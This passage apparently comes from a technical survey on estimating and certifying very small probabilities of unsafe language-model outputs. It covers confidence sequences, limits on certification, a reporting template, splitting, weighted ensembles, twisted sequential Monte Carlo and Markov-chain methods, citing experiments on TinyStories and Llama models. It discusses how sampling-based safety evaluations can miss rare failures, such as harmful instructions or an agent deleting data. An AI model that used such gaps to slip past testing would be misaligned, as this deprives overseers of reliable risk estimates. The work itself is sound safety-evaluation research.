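where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and ρ is a constant, fixed in advance, that sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. If the evaluator tunes ρ for 1,000 samples, the interval extends 3.0 standard errors to each side at that size and 3.6 at 100,000, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. At its tightest, it takes about 2.4 times as many samples to reach the same width. If the evaluator promises not to look before a preset number of samples, another version starts at about 2.8 standard errors.

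For independent samples, the formula assumes that the average of the contribution raised to some power above 2 is finite. Delyon and Portier's central limit theorem for adaptive sampling has almost the same condition. The condition holds in the example where the proposal draws B once in a million samples, yet in 99.9% of runs of 1,000 samples, the interval is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, while μ is 10⁻⁴. The guarantee applies only to large samples, which here means samples that contain B many times.

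### When the risk changes

If μ_t changes during the evaluation, a suitable confidence sequence covers the average of μ₁, …, μ_n, not the current risk. The simple betting interval no longer works because it tests whether one constant μ fits all the data. In an experiment by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, it missed the running average after an abrupt change at step 1,000. They give another construction that tracks this average however μ_t changes. The asymptotic method also has a version for changing averages, under conditions on the variance.

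If the risk never rises from one checkpoint to the next, an upper limit on the average risk across checkpoints is also an upper limit on the current risk. Otherwise, the evaluator can start a new interval for each checkpoint. With five checkpoints and a 1% error allowance for each, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true risks. When n samples drawn without importance sampling include no unsafe outputs, reducing the error allowance from 5% to 1% raises the upper limit from about 3/n to 4.6/n.

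In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that the next session with an AI system contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. This probability can only fall, because each discovery leaves one fewer unknown kind, so an upper limit on its past value also applies to the next session. They write that if the risk could change arbitrarily between draws, knowing when to stop would be "hopeless".

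The method bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. Early discoveries would ruin a single bet, so it spreads the stake over bets that start at different times. In a test on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, it took about 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. The upper limit on that chance held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of 1,000 trials. Using an imperfect judge and checking a random share of its verdicts cut the reference labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

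The method also works when tasks are sampled adaptively, provided the weights are known and never exceed a cap B. Li and colleagues guarantee the cap by drawing a fraction 1/B of the tasks from the target distribution, and they limit the stakes to 1/B. The cap determines what anyone can certify about very rare failures.

### The limit on certification

Suppose the evaluator has drawn n samples and knows only that no unsafe output has a weight above M. There could be a group of outputs that all have weight M and that the proposal draws with total probability s, so the group's probability under the target is Ms. If no sample falls in the group, the data are the same whether the judge would call the group harmless or unsafe. All n draws miss the group with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, which is above 5% when s is below about 3/n. A 95% upper limit that was consistently below 3M/n could therefore be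 too low more than 5% of the time if the group is unsafe.

The betting method gives the same figure when every contribution is zero. With b = 1/M, the wealth after n samples is (1 + m/M)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when m is about 3M/n. A better formula could therefore improve the limit very little. The table shows the limit after 1,000 samples without an unsafe output.

| What the evaluator knows about the weights of unsafe outputs | M | 95% upper limit |
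|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, so all are 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Defensive mixture with a 10% share | 10 | 0.03 |
| Token-by-token mixing, 20% share, 50 tokens | 5⁵⁰ | none below 1 |
| The proposal makes every unsafe output at least 1,000 times as likely | 0.001 | 0.000003 |

The defensive mixture gives a weaker guarantee than plain sampling. About 100 of its 1,000 samples come from the tested model, and 100 plain samples with no unsafe outputs would give the same limit of 0.03. A cap on the weights of all outputs cannot give a better guarantee than plain sampling, because the weights average 1 under the proposal and the cap therefore cannot be below 1.

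The upper limit can be lower than the one from plain sampling only if there is a proof that the proposal makes every unsafe output more likely, including those nobody has seen. Observed weights cannot prove this. In the example with A and B, the largest weight in a typical run is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Using this as M would add only 6 × 10⁻⁸ to the estimate, although B has a weight of 90.

Sometimes the proof follows from the definition of the event. Suppose an agent can destroy data only by issuing a delete command, and one run in 1,000 contains such a command. Sampling only from those runs makes every unsafe run 1,000 times as likely to be drawn, so reviewing 1,000 of them without finding a failure gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate. This reduces the number of reviews by a factor of 1,000 but not the number of runs, since it takes about a million runs to collect 1,000 with delete commands.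 It is most useful when those 1,000 runs are already in the logs.

For most unsafe outputs of a language model, nobody has such a proof, so certifying that μ is below 10⁻⁶ still takes about three million plain samples with no unsafe output among them. Importance sampling can estimate a much smaller probability from a few thousand samples, but its upper limit depends on the assumption that the proposal covers the event. Li and colleagues add that sampling cannot bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

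### What to report

A report should distinguish what the samples show from what the evaluator assumes. The table is a template for a single prompt, with invented entries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A response gives working instructions for making a named toxin |
| Judge | Classifier version 3, score of at least 0.75; two people read every flagged response with a weight above 10⁻⁵, and their verdict replaces the classifier's |
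| Model and period | Checkpoint of 3 November, temperature 1.0, no change during the test |
| Estimate | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, from 4,000 samples with 1,600 unsafe responses |
| Interval and its assumption | 1.8 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ (95%), assuming that the samples represent every part of the event with a substantial share of its probability |
| Limit without that assumption | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (95%), from 100,000 separate plain samples with no unsafe response |
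| Largest weight | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 2% of the total weight of the unsafe responses; no useful cap known |
| Proposal history | Five proposals trained on 60,000 samples; the final one is their equal mixture, frozen before the estimate began |
| Stopping rule | 4,000 samples, fixed before the first draw; no other estimation runs |

The two upper limits differ by a factor of about 14. A developer who needs μ to be below 10⁻⁵ can rely on the lower limit only by assuming that the proposal has not missed a major kind of failure. The proposal history helps readers judge this assumption, so it should include abandoned proposals and any of their estimates that were much higher than the final one.

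If the evaluator looked at the results and could have stopped early, the interval should come from a confidence sequence, and the report should state whether the sequence relies on a known cap or on a large sample. If the model changed during the test, the report should give the number of samples for each checkpoint.

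## Splitting and resampling as alternatives to a learned proposal

The methods so far make unsafe outputs more common by sampling from a different distribution. With splitting, the evaluator keeps sampling from the tested model but copies the partial outputs that have come closest to being unsafe and drops others. This requires a score for how close a partial output is to being unsafe, but no trained proposal.

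### Multiplying easier probabilities

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of easier ones, each containing the next. If E₁ contains E₂, and so on down to the unsafe event E_m, then

μ = P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · … · P(E_m | E_{m−1}).

Evaluators usually define the chain by a series of rising score levels, as in the multilevel cross-entropy method. Suppose there are six levels, a tenth of outputs pass the first, and a tenth of those that pass each level also pass the next, so μ = 10⁻⁶. The evaluator starts 5,400 outputs, and about 540 pass the first level. The evaluator drops the rest, copies the 540 until there are 5,400 again, and lets the tested model continue each copy separately. About 540 of these pass the second level, and the evaluator repeats the process for the remaining levels. The estimate of μ is the product of the six observed fractions.

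Each fraction has a squared relative error of 9/5,400. If the fractions are nearly independent, the squared errors add up to 54/5,400, or 0.01, so the overall relative error is 10%. The whole procedure takes 32,400 samples, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The table shows how many samples are needed for other numbers of equal steps.

| Levels | Chance of passing each level | Samples for 10% relative error |
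|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 10⁻⁶ | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

These figures assume that the copies develop independently. If ten copies share text that already settles the outcome, they are worth only one sample.

### Levels set from the samples

The evaluator rarely knows in advance which score one output in ten will reach. In adaptive multilevel splitting, the samples themselves determine the levels. This need not bias the estimate. For text, the following version is unbiased with any number of samples N:

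1. Draw N complete outputs from the tested model, and record the highest score that each one reaches at any point.
2. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of these highest scores. If it has reached the final level, go to step 5.
3. Remove every output that never rises above the threshold, and multiply the running estimate (initially 1) by the fraction that survives. If none survives, the estimate is zero.
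4. Replace each removed output by picking a survivor at random, copying its text up to the first point where it passed the threshold, and letting the tested model write the rest. Return to step 2.
5. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of the current outputs that the judge flags.

This holds because the running estimate times the fraction of current outputs that are unsafe stays the same on average at every round, which makes this product a martingale like the sums in the section on pooling. Removing outputs below the final level removes only harmless ones, provided that every unsafe output passes that level at some point. The text that follows the point where a surviving output passed the threshold affected neither the threshold nor the output's survival, so it is still an ordinary draw from the tested model. A copy that restarts at that point therefore has the same chance of becoming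 unsafe as the survivor.

Small changes to the procedure break this argument. Copying from the point where a survivor scored highest, instead of where it first passed the threshold, favours text that the procedure has already selected for doing well. Ties also matter, because many outputs can have the same score. Suppose half of all outputs score 0, half score 1, and the event is a score of 1. With two samples, removing everything at or below the threshold gives an average estimate of 0.5, which is correct, but removing only one of two tied samples and allowing its replacement to score 0 again gives 0.44.

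Another common variant sets the threshold at the score of the worst survivor and counts that sample as having passed. Even with independent replacements, this makes the estimate too high by a factor of about 100/99 per threshold if 100 of 1,000 samples survive, or about 5% after five thresholds. If ten of 100 survive, the factor is 10/9, and the estimate is almost 70% too high after five thresholds. The bias disappears as N grows, so this variant is consistent but biased. Averaging many small runs would not remove the bias, because the average converges to μ only if each run is unbiased.

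Prompts and activation vectors have no natural order for regenerating them, so splitting methods usually vary the copies with a Markov chain that stays above the threshold. If the thresholds are fixed beforehand and each move preserves the target distribution above the threshold, the estimate is unbiased even if the chain moves slowly. Choosing the thresholds from the same samples generally makes the estimate only consistent. An evaluator who needs an unbiased estimate can choose the thresholds in a pilot run, then start again with new samples.

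### Weighted ensembles of partial outputs

Splitting by thresholds drops every output below the current level, whereas the weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues keeps some outputs at every level and weights them. It starts with N empty outputs, each of weight 1/N. The tested model extends them all to the next checkpoint, and the evaluator sorts them into bins by how likely they seem to become unsafe. The method then draws about the same number of copies from each occupied bin, choosing outputs at random in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies. After the last checkpoint, the estimate is the total weight of the unsafe outputs.

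In an earlier example, a model began its answer with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 99% of the time, and nine-tenths of the risk came after "Sure". With 1,000 outputs, about ten begin with "Sure". If the evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by first word and gives each bin 500 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002 in the "Sure" bin and 0.00198 in the "Sorry" bin. The estimate then has less than a quarter of the variance of plain sampling. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining variance comes from the "Sorry" bin, which produces an unsafe output in only about one run in 200, so most runs still miss the tenth of the risk that comes after "Sorry".

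The estimate is unbiased for any N. Each partial output's weight is multiplied by its probability of ending in the event, and the sum of these products stays the same on average, both when the tested model extends the outputs and when copies are drawn in proportion to weight. Liu and colleagues can therefore choose the bins and the number of copies using everything observed so far, as long as each occupied bin keeps at least one copy.

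The choice of bins affects only the variance, but the effect is large. A harm score gives little information when an answer is only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues first group outputs by the model's internal activations and switch to the harm score later. They tested this on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. For one prompt, the reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each run used 14,336 samples. Plain sampling needed 2.16 times as many samples as the best version to reach the same accuracy. This ratio was 0.38 for binning by harm score alone and 0.18 for random bins, so both were worse than plain sampling.

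These gains are modest and uncertain. Even for the best version, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. The reference probability comes from about a million plain samples, with only about 13 events. Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' steered proposals and the twisted method described below. The spread of their results implies ratios of about 0.62 and 0.47, so neither beat plain sampling on this prompt.

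In a test on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference than those of the other two methods in all three categories that Liu and colleagues report in their main results. However, these events had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, and each method had 1,024 samples and five runs. For disinformation, where the reference was 2.59%, the estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points between runs, compared with about 0.50 expected from plain sampling with the same budget.

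Activation-based weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for one prompt, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The two competing methods gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals targeted the original event. The weighted ensembles' estimates were within about 2% of the reference. Since the tested model generates all the text in the weighted ensembles, their old samples still give unbiased estimates for any new event.

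### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

In sequential Monte Carlo, the evaluator extends many partial outputs in parallel and repeatedly resamples them in proportion to their weights. Zhao and colleagues add a twist function ψ(s), a learned estimate of how promising the partial output s is. If the proposal draws the next token t with probability q(t | s), the weight of that step is

p(t | s)ψ(st) / (q(t | s)ψ(s)),

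with ψ set to 1 at the start and replaced by the verdict at the end. The estimate is the product of the average weights at each step. It is unbiased if the evaluator freezes the twists and the proposal before the run and they rule out no unsafe output. If ψ were proportional to the true chance of reaching the event, resampling would favour partial outputs in the same proportions as the ideal proposal.

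Earlier work on language models used signals from the text so far, or from a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues train the twists to reflect the final outcome, but Yang and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no event, this training needs examples of the event. In Liu and colleagues' test on Llama, the twisted method found no events for requests about illegal goods, where the event's reference probability was 0.25%.

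Yang and colleagues tried a variant without learned twists. From each partial output, they generated 20 two-token continuations, measured the target token's probability along each one, and resampled the partial outputs according to the average. Over ten single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, this method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated resampling left copies of only a few high-scoring beginnings. This is evidence against using a short look-ahead to guide resampling, but it does not test learned twists.

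Four of the five researchers who worked on the weighted ensemble also wrote *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Liu and colleagues group it with methods that learn a proposal. Any method that adapts its twists needs a fresh run after the learning ends, just as one that adapts its proposal does.

### Splitting over prompts and activations

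Parulekar and Liu use splitting for the setting where prompts are random and the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. They search over the activation vectors from which the model computes its final scores, rather than over prompts. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations of ordinary prompts, then raise a threshold step by step towards the region where the target token scores highest. Between thresholds, a Markov chain varies the vectors that passed the last one, using the gradient of the fitted distribution to keep them close to typical activations.

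This avoids having to know the probability of each prompt, which importance sampling over prompts requires. But the method estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu note that the idealised splitting algorithm is unbiased, and that their method is unbiased only to the extent that the fitted distribution matches the real one. If the fitted distribution gives a dangerous region a tenth of its real probability, more splitting will not correct the estimate.

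The main alternative in the comparison splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This turns n activations into n² candidates, but the parts are often dependent, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of the rare output.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to models whose internals the evaluator cannot see. Its method, RARETRAP, chooses intermediate events of increasing severity from the samples and explores each with a Markov chain. It produces an estimate, along with example prompts and responses at each level of severity. Because the levels and the estimate come from the same Markov chain samples, the estimate is in general consistent but not unbiased.

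### Score-guided Markov chains

A Markov chain can also favour high scores without any thresholds. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample from distributions of the form

p_b(x) = p(x) e^(bS(x)) / Z_b,

where S is a score, b sets the strength of the bias and Z_b makes the probabilities add up to 1. At each step, the chain cuts the current output at a random position, and the model writes a new ending. If the length is fixed, the chain accepts the new output with probability e^(b × change in score), or always if the score has risen. The token probabilities cancel, so the evaluator doesn't need them.

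Dorman and colleagues run chains with several values of b and pool the samples using mixture weights. The target probability p(x) cancels from these weights too, but the constants Z_b remain, and the method has to estimate them from the same samples. The resulting estimates are consistent but not unbiased. In their experiments, they estimated how often TinyStories-8M writes text that is very hard to read, or text with an extremely high or low probability.

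Yang and colleagues tested this method on five single-token events, including the three mentioned earlier for which it found no hits. They counted each of the 128,000 outputs per event as half the computing time of a plain sample, because the chain rewrites only part of each output. Even so, the chains took 1.38 times as much computing time as one Iterative Unalignment estimate, including its training.

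| Event probability | Share of hits, Markov chains | Estimate, Markov chains | Estimate, Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0067% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chains hit the second event about six times as often as plain sampling would. Yang and colleagues, who developed the competing method, used one schedule of biases for all events without tuning it. The strongest bias was 1, which is weak for this score. If a change of wording raised the target token's probability from e⁻¹⁸ to e⁻² at one of the ten positions, the average log probability would rise by 1.6, and the bias would favour the new output by a factor of only about five. Stronger biases might reach rarer events, but they also make chains get stuck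 more easily.

### Choosing between splitting and importance sampling

Splitting works best when a model reaches the event through several moderately unlikely steps. If an event with probability 10⁻⁶ takes six choices in a row with a probability of 0.1 each, the evaluator can copy the outputs that have made the first choice, then the second, and so on. If the event instead takes a single token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ whatever comes before it, all partial outputs are equally promising until that token appears. Even a perfect score then can't show which ones to copy, so splitting is no more efficient than plain sampling. This may partly explain why resampling did so poorly on the single-token events. A trained proposal can raise the probability of such a token directly.

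Splitting is more promising for an agent that must first gain elevated permissions and then delete a database, but the evaluator still needs a score that ranks unfinished runs. Yang and colleagues point out that "important data were deleted" is easy to judge at the end of a run but has no natural measure of progress. An evaluator who tried to learn such a measure from ordinary runs would see only about one example of the event per 1/μ runs.

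Importance sampling requires exact token probabilities under two models and a proposal that covers every kind of failure. Threshold splitting and weighted ensembles require neither, because their estimates don't use a ratio of probabilities. Long outputs therefore don't multiply small errors into huge weights, and disagreements between scoring programs have no effect. The evaluator only needs to be able to restart the model from a partial output and restore the state of any files or tools that an agent has changed.

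A poorly chosen score can still make both methods miss failures. If it gives low values to answers that begin with a refusal, threshold splitting will drop them early, and most runs will miss the failures that follow a refusal. The weighted ensemble keeps such answers, but too few to find a rare failure among them. Outputs from one run also share ancestors, so the usual error formula for independent samples does not apply. The evaluator should instead estimate the error by repeating the whole run and comparing the results.

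When the event is known and exact probabilities are available, a trained proposal has a much stronger record than splitting, with gains of several orders of magnitude on single tokens compared with a factor of about two for the weighted ensemble. Splitting is the better choice when the probabilities are unavailable or the definition of the event may change. It can also be used to check importance sampling, since the score that guides splitting and the trained proposal may miss different failures.

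### Extrapolating from more common failures

Some methods extrapolate from more common events instead of sampling the rare one. Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, fit a curve to the highest estimates, and extend it to predict the highest probability among the many more queries that a deployed model will receive. The method extrapolates across queries, so it still needs an estimate for each test query.

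Pernice and Aranguri's method instead fits a curve across blends of the tested model and an unsafe version, and extrapolates it. The fit uses only blends that comply less than half the time, because the log-linear pattern holds only there. The same procedure could cover a whole evaluation with a pass-or-fail result, such as whether an automated attacker succeeds within a multi-turn conversation, without requiring token probabilities.

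Both estimates are biased, and neither converges to the true value if the curve has the wrong shape. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example for blended logits. If the unsafe version has learned to insult users only with the word "numbskull", giving it more weight in the blend makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon". The extrapolation then misses the tested model's chance of saying "buffoon", however well the curve fits.
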